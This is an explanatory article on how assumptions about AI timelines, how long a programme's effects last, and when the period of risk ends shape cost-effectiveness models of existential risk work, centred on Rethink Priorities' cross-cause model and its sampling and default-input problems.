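# How AI timelines, persistence and the end of the risk period shape cost-effectiveness models of existential risk work

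## What these models calculate

Cost-effectiveness models of existential risk work estimate how much good a donor does by paying for efforts to make a global catastrophe less likely. Most come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. The most elaborate come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes. A donor choosing between mosquito nets, better conditions for farmed hens and research on AI safety needs a common measure for all three, and for AI safety that measure has to cover an event that has never happened. The results therefore depend heavily on assumptions about when AI will become able to transform the world, for good or ill (the AI transition), how long a programme's effect lasts, and whether the danger ever passes.

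### Catastrophes, expected value and the unit of account

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, traces much of the present interest in existential risk to that comparison. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. If the survivors recovered, the war that kills 99% would be a smaller catastrophe rather than an existential one. The looser term "global catastrophic risk" covers both kinds of catastrophe.

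Several of the models count only extinction, even where the papers use the word "existential". Muñoz Morán calls that usage a misnomer in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. Counting only extinction makes the arithmetic easier, because every year after extinction has zero value, but it leaves out futures in which humanity survives and things still go badly.

To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has the same expected value as one that will certainly save 100. Ranking programmes by expected value sometimes means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous success to a smaller but certain one. For this reason, Rethink Priorities also studied other decision rules, including risk-averse ones, in *Causes and uncertainty* (2023).

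Payoffs also need a unit, and health economists use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. A disease's total is the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with a disability, which are multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as two. According to the overview *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the unit dates from 1993. Its developers wanted to measure the global burden of disease in DALYs and the benefit of treatments in DALYs averted.

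When Rethink Priorities introduced its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM) in autumn 2023, it reported every result as the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000, whether the money went to malaria nets, hens or AI safety. For animals, the modellers scale the figure by the probability that a species is sentient and by its capacity for welfare. For existential risk, they count years of human life, and over a long future nearly all of those years belong to people not yet born.

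Counting those years is a large moral assumption. Someone who thinks that nobody owes anything to people who may never exist can accept the DALY for malaria and reject it for extinction. Rethink Priorities' 2026 cross-cause model makes that disagreement easier to express. According to its *Methodology*, the model separates life-years saved from life-years "enabled" (lived by people born later) and weights each separately under each moral view, relative to a weight of 1 for a human year lived with disability.

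### Yearly and cumulative risk

Forecasters usually state the risk of catastrophe for a long period, such as a century. A model that deals with the date of an event needs yearly risk: the chance that a catastrophe of a given kind happens in one year, given that it has not happened before. If the yearly risk is *r* and stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative risk *R* is whatever remains:

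*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and, in the other direction,

*r* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*)

Muñoz Morán considers a 20% chance of extinction in 100 years. The chance of survival is then 0.8, so (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.8, and the yearly risk *r* is 0.2229%. (The text at one point mistakenly gives one in five as the chance of surviving the century, but the footnote with the derivation is correct.) Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.2%, which is a little too low because a catastrophe in year 80 can only happen if none came in the 79 years before. Division is accurate enough for small risks over short periods. For example, a yearly risk of 0.05% adds up to 0.995% over 20 years, while multiplying 0.05% by 20 gives 1%.

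Converting to annual risk also makes it easier to compare forecasts that cover different periods. Thorstad cites two examples. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. The conference estimate is higher, but it covers twelve more years. Spread evenly over the years, both figures come to about 0.23% a year.

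If the risk changes over time, one multiplies the chances of surviving each separate year:

*p*ₜ = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the probability that humanity is still there at the end of year *t*. The earliest models of this type took the century as their shortest unit. Muñoz Morán objects that they could not handle near-term AI timelines at all, and this is plainly right: an AI transition ten years away and one seventy years away would fall into the same period.

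### The core equation

Most of the models are elaborations of one short formula:

benefit per dollar = Δ*p* × *V* ÷ *C*

Here Δ*p* is the change a programme makes to the probability of survival, *V* is the value of the future if humanity survives, and *C* is the cost. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about Rethink Priorities' work, Clatterbuck (2024) splits the calculation into the same three parts.

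*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), an early estimate, uses the formula in its simplest form. It assumes that $250 billion of spending would remove 1% of the existential risk from biological threats, and that such a catastrophe would eliminate 10¹⁶ life-years. The low end of its first risk estimate is a 0.05% chance of such a catastrophe in a century. The spending would therefore raise the probability of survival by 1% of 0.05%, or five in a million. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ gives an expected gain of 50 billion life-years, at $5 each.

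That result comes almost entirely from the size of *V*. If we count only the next hundred years, with eight billion people alive throughout, *V* drops to 800 billion life-years and the cost per life-year rises to $62,500, even though the programme's effect on the risk is unchanged.

The 1% in this estimate is a relative risk reduction, meaning 1% of the existing risk. It is easy to confuse with a reduction of one percentage point, which here would be 2,000 times as large. Researchers often state absolute reductions in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Clatterbuck reports that in surveys, researchers typically estimate that an effective project reduces risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars.

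Those figures describe projects that work, but many projects do nothing, and some backfire by raising the risk they were meant to lower. Clatterbuck describes a scenario by a colleague, Laura Duffy, in which a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that any effect it has is good. If a bad effect were as large as a good one, a project that removes 10 basis points when it succeeds would remove 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) × 10 = 0.2 basis points on average. Duffy assumed that the harm would be smaller than the benefit, which makes the average higher, but the drop from 10 to 0.2 gives an idea of how much the chances of no effect and of backfire can matter.

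*V* is harder to model. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, objects to models that treat it as a fixed value obtained only if humanity reaches its full potential. Such models assign no value to partial success, such as a civilisation that lasts for 1,000 centuries and then dies out. Their users can also mistakenly treat this century's risk as the only risk to reaching that potential. Muñoz Morán makes a related argument that quick estimates, including Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, are sound only in a few special cases, mostly ones in which risk and value never change.

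The remedy is to build up the value of the future year by year, multiplying the value *v*ₜ of each year by the chance that humanity lives to see it:

*V* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + …

In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the yearly existential risk is 0.2229% for a century and 0.01% after that, every year is worth the same, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. The expected value of the future is then about 5,117 years like the present one, with about 90 of those in the first century. If the risk stayed at 0.2229%, the total would be about 448.

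With the formula opened up like this, one can see where the assumptions about time go in.

Persistence is the number of years a programme keeps a risk below the level it would otherwise have had. It is used to calculate Δ*p*. A programme with a relative risk reduction *f* and a persistence of *P* years replaces *r*ₜ with (1 − *f*)*r*ₜ in each of the first *P* years and leaves *r*ₜ unchanged in later years.

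The date of the AI transition determines when the risk from the transition itself occurs. A programme whose effect has worn off by then does not reduce that risk. The date can matter just as much for programmes unrelated to AI if the modeller believes that the transition will also end other dangers, because pandemics and nuclear war could then cause harm only in the years before it.

An early end to the risk period has two opposing effects on estimated cost-effectiveness. It reduces Δ*p*, because a programme has fewer dangerous years to make safer. It also makes survival more valuable, because humanity can expect to last longer if it survives the period, which explains the gap between 448 and 5,117. Many arguments for existential risk work rely on this second effect through the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives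 this period.

Persistence and the end of the risk period determine a programme's effective window, the years in which its effect is active and the risk it targets is still present. A vaccine platform that would work for 50 years has an effective window of 20 years if the threat of pandemics disappears in year 20.

### Three programmes compared

A small example with invented numbers can show these inputs one at a time. Suppose that the AI transition comes at the end of year 20 and carries a 10% chance of extinction. Until then, the yearly extinction risk is 0.05% from pandemics and 0.02% from nuclear war. Afterwards there is no extinction risk. Three programmes, one for each danger, cost the same, and each removes 1% of the risk it targets for as long as that risk exists.

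Without any of them, the chance that humanity survives is

0.9995²⁰ × 0.9998²⁰ × 0.9 = 0.990 × 0.996 × 0.9 ≈ 0.887

The AI programme lowers the risk of the transition from 10% to 9.9%, which raises the last factor to 0.901. The gain is 0.990 × 0.996 × 0.001, or about 0.099 percentage points. This is slightly less than 0.1 because in about 1.4% of cases a pandemic or a nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe before the transition. The biosecurity programme lowers its yearly risk from 0.05% to 0.0495%, so the first factor becomes 0.999505²⁰, and the nuclear programme changes the second factor in the same way.

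| Programme | Extinction risk without it | Extinction risk with it | Gain in survival probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10%, once, in year 20 | 9.9% | 0.099 |
| Biosecurity | 0.05% a year for 20 years | 0.0495% a year | 0.0089 |
| Nuclear | 0.02% a year for 20 years | 0.0198% a year | 0.0036 |

AI work leads biosecurity by about 11 to 1 and nuclear work by about 28 to 1. Most of the first ratio comes from dividing a 10% AI risk by a 1% pandemic risk (0.05% a year for 20 years). The rest arises because anyone the biosecurity programme saves from a pandemic still has a one in ten chance of not surviving the later AI transition, which reduces the programme's gain by a tenth.

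The value of the future, *V*, does not affect this ranking. The future after year 20 is the same whichever programme helped people survive to reach it, so *V* cancels, as does the cost. (The example ignores the value of the 20 years themselves, which is small compared with that of a long future.) A larger *V* would make all three programmes more cost-effective relative to malaria nets without changing their order.

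The 11 to 1 ratio depends on the invented risks, and real modellers' risk estimates are not much more certain. Rethink Priorities describes the division of extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes as uncertain, and warns that small changes in the shares can move significant portions of the money in its 2026 model. The ratio also depends on timing. The example assumes a transition in year 20, effects that last until the risk is gone, and complete safety from then on, and changing any of these assumptions would change the ratio.

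### Where the models come from

This line of models begins with an unpublished manuscript by Ord, *Modelling Risk Reduction*, which multiplied survival chances century by century. Ord found that, with constant risk and constant value, removing a share *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* times the value of one century, however high the risk is. Sittler, whose paper later circulated under the name Tom Adamczewski, started from Ord's model and added cases in which risk falls later or a programme's effects last. Thorstad used Ord's result and several extensions of it to challenge the priority of existential risk work. In autumn 2023 Rethink Priorities published the CURVE series (for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), in which Muñoz Morán moved the model from centuries to years and let persistence vary. The series also included the CCM, an interactive tool, and Clatterbuck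 presented the work in 2024. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donors' money among charitable funds, and Donor Compass, a questionnaire that turns a donor's beliefs into an allocation. Both use the 2026 cross-cause model, which sorts each fund's effects into six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500.

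## The structure of the Rethink Priorities model of 2023–24

The CCM estimates the gain in survival probability from a project by simulating the future many thousands of times, with and without the project, and averaging the differences. In the three-programme example, a few multiplications give the exact gain. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities introduced the CCM on 3 November 2023. It runs in a web browser, and users can enter their own inputs.

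One of the tool's two modules estimates what a project achieves directly, with separate sub-models for global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For global health, Rethink Priorities took benchmark estimates from outside sources, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, and put a range of uncertainty around each. The animal welfare sub-model starts from the size of a farmed population, the share of it that a campaign reaches, the improvement in welfare and the cost. Rethink Priorities put the most work into the existential risk sub-model.

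The second module estimates the value of research that might redirect money within global health or animal welfare. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on a programme that averts 20 DALYs per $1,000, and a study has a 5% chance of moving that money to a programme that averts 25. The expected gain is 5% of 50,000 DALYs, or 2,500. If the study costs $100,000, spending that money on the original programme instead would avert 2,000 DALYs, so the study is narrowly worth funding. This module does not cover existential risk, and the rest of this section describes the sub-model that does.

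### Risk eras

A user first enters a series of risk eras, each with a length and a constant yearly risk of human extinction. A user who believes in the time of perils can enter a high yearly risk at the start and a very low one later, while one who doubts it can enter the same risk throughout.

The default settings have four eras, and the third ends about 1,000 years from now. Rethink Priorities' overview of the model doesn't list the default yearly risks or the shares of them that come from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It gives only the general assumption that the yearly risk is fairly low even if the risk per century is high. A later version of the overview adds a link to the public code.

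The date of the AI transition enters the model only through the risk eras, and Rethink Priorities describes no separate input for it. To reproduce the three-programme example, a user would set a yearly risk of about 0.07% for 20 years, then 10% for one year, then zero from there on. To move the transition to year 50, the user would lengthen the first era to 50 years.

This works only if the user sets the eras to match the timeline. A user who expects a 10% extinction risk from AI this century might enter it as one era of 100 years. Spread evenly, the risk is 0.105% a year, or only 2.1% over the first 20 years. An AI safety project whose effect lasts 20 years would then act on about a fifth of the risk, even if the user is certain that the transition will come in year 15. A user who is unsure of the date can run the model once for each plausible date and weight each result by the date's probability.

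One commenter on the launch post objected that some projects might change the level of risk permanently, for example by helping to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people that does what they want). A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that a user who expects such a system within 100 years could set the risk very low after the next century and treat the project as a small boost to the system's eventual discovery. The safe period then applies whichever project the user assesses, so the model assigns more value to any project that helps humanity reach it, whether the project works on AI or on pandemics. The team member also pointed out that a user might not think that either aligned superintelligence or extinction is inevitable. The CCM also does not model "trajectory changes", meaning lasting changes in how well the future goes, though the team thought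 that these could matter a great deal.

### One run of the model

The user also enters what the project costs, how likely it is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much of the yearly risk it removes if it works. Most of these inputs are probability distributions. In outline, a single run then goes as follows.

1. The software draws one value from each range. It might draw a project that costs $1 billion and, when it works, removes 1% of the yearly extinction risk from pandemics.
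2. It draws whether the project does nothing, works or backfires.
3. It draws whether a catastrophe happens in the next few decades, with the project and without it. The modellers assume that the project has no effect on risk after that.
4. If the project has made the difference between extinction and survival, the software works out how long humanity lasts and counts the human life-years gained or lost, up to a cutoff year.
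5. It divides the result by the cost.

Most runs end at the third step with a result of zero, because the project changes nothing.

| Without the project | With the project | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Humanity survives | Zero |
| Extinction | Extinction | Zero |
| Extinction | Humanity survives | Life-years gained |
| Humanity survives | Extinction | Life-years lost |

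Suppose that in one run a pandemic would have killed everyone in year 14, but with the $1 billion project humanity lasts until year 700. With eight billion people alive throughout, the gain is about 5.5 trillion life-years, or 5.5 million per $1,000. If the project changes nothing in the other 149,999 runs of a batch of 150,000, the average gain is 37 life-years per $1,000, all of it from that one run.

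Rethink Priorities could have reached the same average more simply by discounting. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, one can take 30% off its value. The model draws the events at random instead because a discount hides how often a project achieves nothing, and some risk-averse decision rules depend on that frequency. The 149,999 zeros would matter, for example, to a donor who hates to waste money.

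One commenter argued that a project's effect is never exactly zero, so a model should not give zero a large probability. The team replied that a draw of zero means that the project averted no disaster, even if it changed the probability of one, and that having many identical results also allows shortcuts in the computation. The commenter accepted this. Another commenter asked why users enter a range for something that is already a probability, since a project whose chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5% has a 3% chance of success. The team agreed, and said that it had separated the range from the probability for conceptual clarity.

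### The cutoff year and the settlement of space

By default, the CCM stops counting in the year 3023, and until then the Earth's capacity limits the population. Few people hold an ethical view that makes 1,000 years the right horizon. One commenter called it extremely short for anyone who gives full weight to all future people, and several times too long for the "common-sense" case, which rests on the next few generations. Rethink Priorities replied that its team had disagreed about the default and settled on 1,000 years as a compromise. A user with either view should therefore change the cutoff before drawing conclusions from the results.

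A later cutoff raises the estimated value of existential risk work but not of global health work, because the global health estimates are fixed figures per dollar with no stream of later benefits. A commenter noted that cash transfers, for example, might put a local economy on a higher growth path for decades. The team replied that it had modelled the kind of value people traditionally ascribe to each cause, and that the choice of which side effects to add could end up deciding the answer. That seems reasonable over a few decades, but it leaves a serious gap over 50,000 years, because the model then includes very remote effects for existential risk work and none for the other causes.

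Once the cutoff is late enough, the modellers assume that people settle other star systems, and that the settled region grows outwards at the same constant speed in every direction. The user sets this speed, the density of inhabitable systems and the population of each. After *t* years at speed *s*, the settled region is a sphere with a volume of

(4/3) × π × (*s* × *t*)³

so the population grows with the cube of time. Suppose that settlement begins at once at 1% of the speed of light, that each 1,000 cubic light-years contain one inhabitable system, and that each system holds eight billion people. People would live in about four systems after 1,000 years, 4,200 after 10,000 years and 524,000 after 50,000 years. If nothing goes wrong, the total over 50,000 years is about 5 × 10¹⁹ life-years, compared with 8 × 10¹² for 1,000 years on Earth. The horizon is 50 times as long and the total is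 6.5 million times as large.

Some readers thought even this was far too modest. One commenter expected technologically mature civilisations to send out probes at nearly the speed of light and put stars to far more valuable uses than supporting biological humans, and feared that the model would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The Rethink Priorities team agreed that the model underestimates the expected value of the far future, but pointed out that the settings for space, which appear only when the user extends the cutoff, allow expansion near the speed of light and a quintillion minds around each star. The model can only represent a population that stays constant or grows with the cube of time, and it leaves out the end of the universe. It also assumes that future people have the same welfare as people today.

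In another reply, a team member argued that the exact size of the future matters little for the tool's purpose. Once a user allows for very large populations, preventing extinction has an enormous expected return, and the remaining question is how the user feels about a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Assuming an even larger population does not change the project's chance of success. As in the three-programme example, it also does not change the ranking of AI, biosecurity and nuclear work, unless much of a project's value comes from disasters that humanity survives.

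### Smaller catastrophes and bad futures

The CCM counts those disasters separately. A project can prevent a smaller catastrophe, an extinction or neither, and the model adds the human life-years gained from preventing each.

The relative weight of extinction and smaller catastrophes depends on the cutoff year. A smaller catastrophe that kills 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years causes a loss of four billion life-years. Extinction with a horizon of 1,000 years causes a loss of about eight trillion, 2,000 times as many. If the smaller catastrophe is also 2,000 times as likely, and a project reduces both risks in the same proportion, the two contribute equally to the project's value. With the 50,000-year future described above, extinction is about 13 billion times as bad as the smaller catastrophe, whose contribution becomes negligible. Rethink Priorities reported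 that under the default settings, much of the value of work on natural disasters and biological risk comes from relatively small disasters.

Like some other models, the CCM counts extinction but no other existential catastrophe. When a commenter complained that it seemed to treat existential risk as if it were just extinction risk, the team confirmed that it leaves out other outcomes as bad as extinction.

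This omission probably matters most for AI. One commenter put existential risk from all causes at perhaps 30%, but the chance that nobody would be left to use the universe's resources at only about 0.1%. On that view, nearly all of the risk concerns who ends up in control. The CCM can count an AI takeover that kills everyone as extinction, but it treats a takeover or permanent dictatorship that leaves people alive as ordinary survival. It can also overstate losses. As another commenter observed, humans might one day give way to AI successors who make good use of the future, and a model that counts only human life-years would record that as a total loss.

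### Why 150,000 samples were not enough

The CCM uses a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average from a large number of random draws. At launch it drew 150,000 samples for each result, which is plenty for malaria nets. For existential risk over a long future, Rethink Priorities found that the average switched between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of samples.

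One user ran into a related problem with a small biosecurity project. The user set the speed of expansion to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the yearly extinction risk in the last era to one in 100 million, but still never saw a value above about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. According to the team, the samples probably contained some smaller catastrophes that the project had prevented, but no extinctions. The enormous future had no effect on the result because no sample depended on it. When the team raised the probability of extinction, very large values appeared.

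Another commenter guessed that a project might avert extinction in about one run in 100,000. Suppose a project changes whether humanity survives at that rate, and backfires in a quarter of those cases. A batch of 150,000 runs would contain 1.5 such cases on average, and about 22% of batches would contain none. Even if every future were equally valuable, the standard error (the typical gap between a batch's average and the true average) would be 1.6 times the true average. With a billion runs, it would fall to 2%.

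The standard error is much larger when futures vary in size. If the population grows with the cube of time and the yearly extinction risk is constant, most futures end while they are still fairly small, and a few last long enough to become gigantic. With no cutoff, this alone multiplies the standard error by about eight. If the speed of settlement also ranges from 0.1% to 10% of the speed of light, with equal probability for each doubling, the error grows by another factor of about 2.6. With 150,000 runs, the standard error is then about 36 times the true average. It falls to 44% of the average with a billion runs and 14% with ten billion. These assumptions are illustrative, but they lead to the same scale of computation as Rethink Priorities reported.

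The sign of the average can flip because a single gigantic future may outweigh everything else in a batch. The average is positive if the project saved that future and negative if the project backfired and destroyed it. A team member estimated that if work on existential risk backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of batches will have a negative average.

That reply was to a commenter who suspected that the cause was division by numbers close to zero. The team member instead attributed the problem to population growth, saying that a 1% difference in its rate can make a huge difference over 50,000 years. If "rate" means the speed of settlement, this is true only in absolute numbers, because a 1% higher speed gives a volume about 3% larger at any date. The very wide ranges for speed and for the time until extinction matter far more, since ten times the speed gives a thousand times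 the volume.

Rethink Priorities concluded that expected value is knowable in principle, but that nobody can predict the value that any single project will actually produce. With enough samples, the average settles on the figure that the user's assumptions imply, but more samples don't make those assumptions less uncertain. For example, nobody knows how fast people could settle other stars, or whether they could do it at all.

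The tool lets users look at only the most probable 99% or 95% of outcomes. Clatterbuck described this option in the 2024 talk as a way to see what will probably happen. If a project makes a difference in one run in 100,000, cutting the most extreme 1% of runs removes every such run, so the tool always shows no effect. The option is informative for work on hens or malaria nets, but for work on extinction risk it mostly shows that a project is unlikely to make a difference.

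The CCM also samples each input independently, although some inputs are probably correlated in the real world, and more computing cannot fix this. Rethink Priorities gave the example that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, their expected value could be massively negative. Suppose a project succeeds in three modest futures worth 1 each and backfires in one future worth 10. The total is −7, even though successes outnumber backfires three to one. A correlation between backfiring and fast settlement is plausible for AI, since rapid progress could make both misjudged interventions and fast settlement more likely. The team knew of no specific correlation that it should have included, but it warned that the possibility should make people hesitant to accept the results.

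A commenter pointed out that the CCM draws fresh values for each project, even for assumptions that two projects share, such as the level of extinction risk. The first sample may therefore use a high risk for one project and a low risk for the other. With enough samples the two averages are still comparable, but the results understate how confident a user can be that one project is better than the other.

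### Exact calculation as an alternative

These problems led a commenter to ask why the team had used random samples at all. If cost-effectiveness is essentially a product of several uncertain quantities, one can calculate its distribution with a formula, or with numerical integration where no formula exists. This would be more accurate and might also be faster.

Rethink Priorities replied mainly that simulation is more flexible. A simulation can accommodate almost any change, whereas an exact method fails completely once someone adds a feature it cannot handle, and the team did not want to limit itself at the start. It also thought an exact method would be hard to apply to the time until extinction across several risk eras and to the distinction between extinction and smaller catastrophes. The commenter doubted that the eras were much of an obstacle, because the probabilities follow a simple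 rule within each one.

For the expected value, the commenter was right. If the population is constant, the expected number of years humanity lives through in an era of *L* years with yearly risk *r* is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*) ÷ *r*

multiplied by the chance of reaching the era in the first place. Muñoz Morán's example of a risky century followed by a long, safer period needs just two such terms, about 90 years and 5,027 years, to reach its total of 5,117. A population that grows with the cube of time makes the sums longer without requiring any random draws. The independence of the inputs helps too, since the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

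Michael Dickens, who had helped to build the CCM as a contractor, had the same idea during development. Dickens explained that the team lacked the capacity for it, because good numerical integration is hard to program for every kind of distribution a user might enter. After the launch, Dickens wrote such methods in spare time as an extension of Squigglepy, the software library the CCM uses for its distributions. Adding them to the CCM would still have taken a long time, because much of its code depends on random samples.

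As a compromise, another commenter proposed calculating exactly the small probability that a project averts extinction, and using the 150,000 samples only for the value of the future. Every sample would then contribute to the estimate, instead of one or two per batch. This looks like the best of the suggestions for anyone who mainly wants the average. Someone who wants the full spread of outcomes can combine the two parts afterwards. The team told the first commenter that it was already working on more direct calculations where possible. It also promised an update within days that would let users choose the number of samples, up to billions.

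### Whose numbers are the defaults?

The CCM has a default value for every input. One commenter warned that Rethink Priorities underestimated how much people would rely on these defaults, especially the people it most wanted to influence. The commenter also thought that the defaults were far from the average view of people who had studied the questions, and that those for existential risk were too conservative.

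The team called this criticism fair. It had intended to provide somewhat authoritative numbers but could not agree on them, and decided to distance itself from the defaults instead. Where opinions differed, as they did over the cutoff year, it chose a value in the middle. A team member later described the values as the best guesses of people on the team, which were not always reached systematically. The team liked the idea of letting users switch between several sets of defaults that represented different views.

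Commenters soon found defaults that were hard to defend. A project against natural disasters had about the same cost-effectiveness as two AI projects, although natural disasters seem far less likely to cause extinction. The commenter who noticed this decided to trust the defaults for existential risk very little. The team answered that this was the right attitude, although it saw nothing obviously wrong with this result over a horizon of 1,000 years. A very large AI project was also more likely to have no effect than a small one. A commenter thought this was backwards, and the team agreed. The global health benchmarks had problems too. Direct cash transfers averted about 2 DALYs per $1,000 in the tool, while Rethink Priorities had elsewhere derived 1.2 from GiveWell's estimates. The team said that it had not meant to revise the earlier figure, and that users should trust these benchmarks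 only to within about a factor of ten.

There was a more substantial disagreement about the large AI project, which costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success by default. One commenter found that chance far too pessimistic. A team member replied that the technical problems may be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough that others will solve them anyway, and that between those extremes someone still has to persuade developers and governments to adopt the solutions. They conceded that a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, good or bad, so it might be more realistic to assume a higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance that the effect is good. The chance of success is the number a user most needs here, but it depends on a judgement about politics and engineering that a simulation can't provide.

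The disclaimers protect users who already have opinions. Someone who has never thought about the yearly risk of extinction in 2600 has little choice but to keep the default, and will get a precise-looking answer based on a number the model's developers do not endorse. Alternative sets of defaults, each with a named advocate and a written justification, would have served such users better than a warning.

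It is hard to tell how much any of this affected real decisions. The critic who feared an error of 10²⁰ pointed out that Rethink Priorities intended to use the model to assess its own research projects. The organisation meant to use the research module for this, which covers only global health and animal welfare, so the extinction defaults would not directly affect the results. Rethink Priorities also said that some organisations had looked closely at the CCM and discussed its implications with the team, but gave no details.

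## Representing the date when advanced AI arrives

A CCM user who comes to expect the AI transition in year 50 instead of year 20 has to change the risk eras. The user could, for example, give the extra 30 years the same yearly risk from AI as the first 20, or move all of the AI risk 30 years later. This choice determines whether the date affects the ranking of AI and biosecurity work.

### Constant yearly risk or a single lump

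The simplest approach treats AI as a hazard like pandemics, with a constant yearly risk until the transition ends the era. A later date then means more years of exposure. The CCM's eras lend themselves to this approach, and Muñoz Morán also uses risks that stay constant for many years at a time.

The alternative is to model all of the AI risk as a lump at the transition, whenever that comes. The three-programme example uses a lump of 10% in year 20.

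To compare the two, we change only the date in the example. The constant encoding uses a yearly rate of 0.525%, which compounds to 10% over 20 years.

| Transition at the end of | Total AI risk, lump | AI's lead over biosecurity, lump | Total AI risk, constant yearly risk | AI's lead over biosecurity, constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 10% | 44 to 1 | 2.6% | just over 10.5 to 1 |
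| Year 20 | 10% | 11 to 1 | 10% | just over 10.5 to 1 |
| Year 50 | 10% | 4 to 1 | 23% | just over 10.5 to 1 |

With a lump, the AI programme is worth almost the same at every date. It adds 0.0997 percentage points to the chance of survival if the transition comes in year 5, and 0.0966 if it comes in year 50. The biosecurity programme's gain grows almost tenfold, from 0.0022 to 0.0217 points, because it reduces pandemic risk for ten times as many years. The ratio of the AI programme's gain to the biosecurity programme's is roughly 222 divided by the number of years until the transition. The AI programme raises the chance of survival by a factor of 0.901/0.9, or 0.111%, while the biosecurity programme raises it by 0.0005% for each year it runs, and 0.111 divided by 0.0005 is 222. The ratio of the AI programme's gain to the nuclear programme's shrinks in the same way, from 111 in year 5 to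 11 in year 50.

If the yearly risk is constant, a later date increases the years both programmes have to work on by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But the total AI risk rises. Moving AI's arrival from year 5 to year 50 makes that total nearly nine times as high, even if the modeller only meant to change the date.

The problem comes from lengthening an era without changing its yearly risk, rather than from using eras at all. Leaving the yearly risk unchanged is the easiest thing to do when length and yearly risk are separate inputs. A user who instead spreads the same 10% total risk over each new length (2.1% a year for five years, or 0.21% a year for 50) gets leads of 43 to 1 and 4.2 to 1, close to the results for the lump.

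*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a forum post introducing two calculators that estimate the chance that humanity eventually settles other star systems, makes the best argument for the lump. Their developer argues that nuclear weapons and biotechnology threaten civilisation for as long as they exist, and can set it back several times in much the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, should instead lead quickly to extinction, to lasting safety, or to business as usual with a powerful new tool that people can also use as a weapon. Extinction and lasting safety would each come soon after AGI or not at all. The developer adds that if even a friendly AGI left a substantial yearly risk from unfriendly ones, one of them would eventually kill everyone, and there would be no long-term future to protect.

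That last step does not always hold, since a yearly risk that shrinks fast enough never adds up to certainty. But the main point seems right for a takeover by a superintelligence. It seems less right for the business-as-usual case, or for the damage people could do with AI systems well short of the transition, because those dangers accumulate year by year. A modeller who thinks the 10% divides about equally between the two kinds of risk can mix the encodings. AI's lead is then about 26 to 1 for year 5, 11 to 1 for year 20 and 7.5 to 1 for year 50.

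The assumption of constant risk is hard to defend for any hazard over very long eras. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of the CURVE models, one participant agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long and hoped for versions of the models in which it decays.

The encoding can also determine whether a pause in AI development looks worthwhile. Suppose governments postpone the transition from year 5 to year 20. With a constant yearly risk, the pause only adds 15 years of danger from AI, raising the total AI risk from 2.6% to 10%. With a lump of risk at the transition, the pause adds about 1% risk from 15 more years of exposure to pandemics and nuclear war, but it also gives safety researchers those years to shrink the lump. The pause reduces total risk if they shrink the lump from 10% to below about 9%. A model that takes the date as a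 fixed input leaves out the benefit of changing it, so anyone assessing a campaign for a pause has to run the model with two dates and compare the results.

### Progress years

A third encoding makes risk depend on the level of technology instead of the calendar year. The more detailed of the two calculators in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* does this. It measures technology in progress years, the number of years of steady development from 1945, without global setbacks, that it would take to reach a given level. After looking at historical GDP, the developer placed the world of 2023 at about progress year 70, although 78 calendar years had passed. Users can choose another measure of progress, and someone who thinks the space race could easily have gone much further might put the present considerably lower.

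Each progress year has its own yearly probabilities of extinction, of collapse to an industrial or preindustrial society, and of settling other planets. By default they follow an S-shaped curve. For a threat that first appears in progress year *E*, the yearly risk in progress year *x* is

*B* ÷ (1 + *z*^(−*A*) × e^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*x* − *E*) ÷ *C*

*B* is the maximum yearly risk from the threat, and *C* sets how slowly the risk builds up. *A* sets the steepness of the curve and is normally 2. If *C* is 50, the risk reaches 29% of its maximum after 25 progress years, 73% after 50 and 97% after 100. The calculator then adds a small term for background risk.

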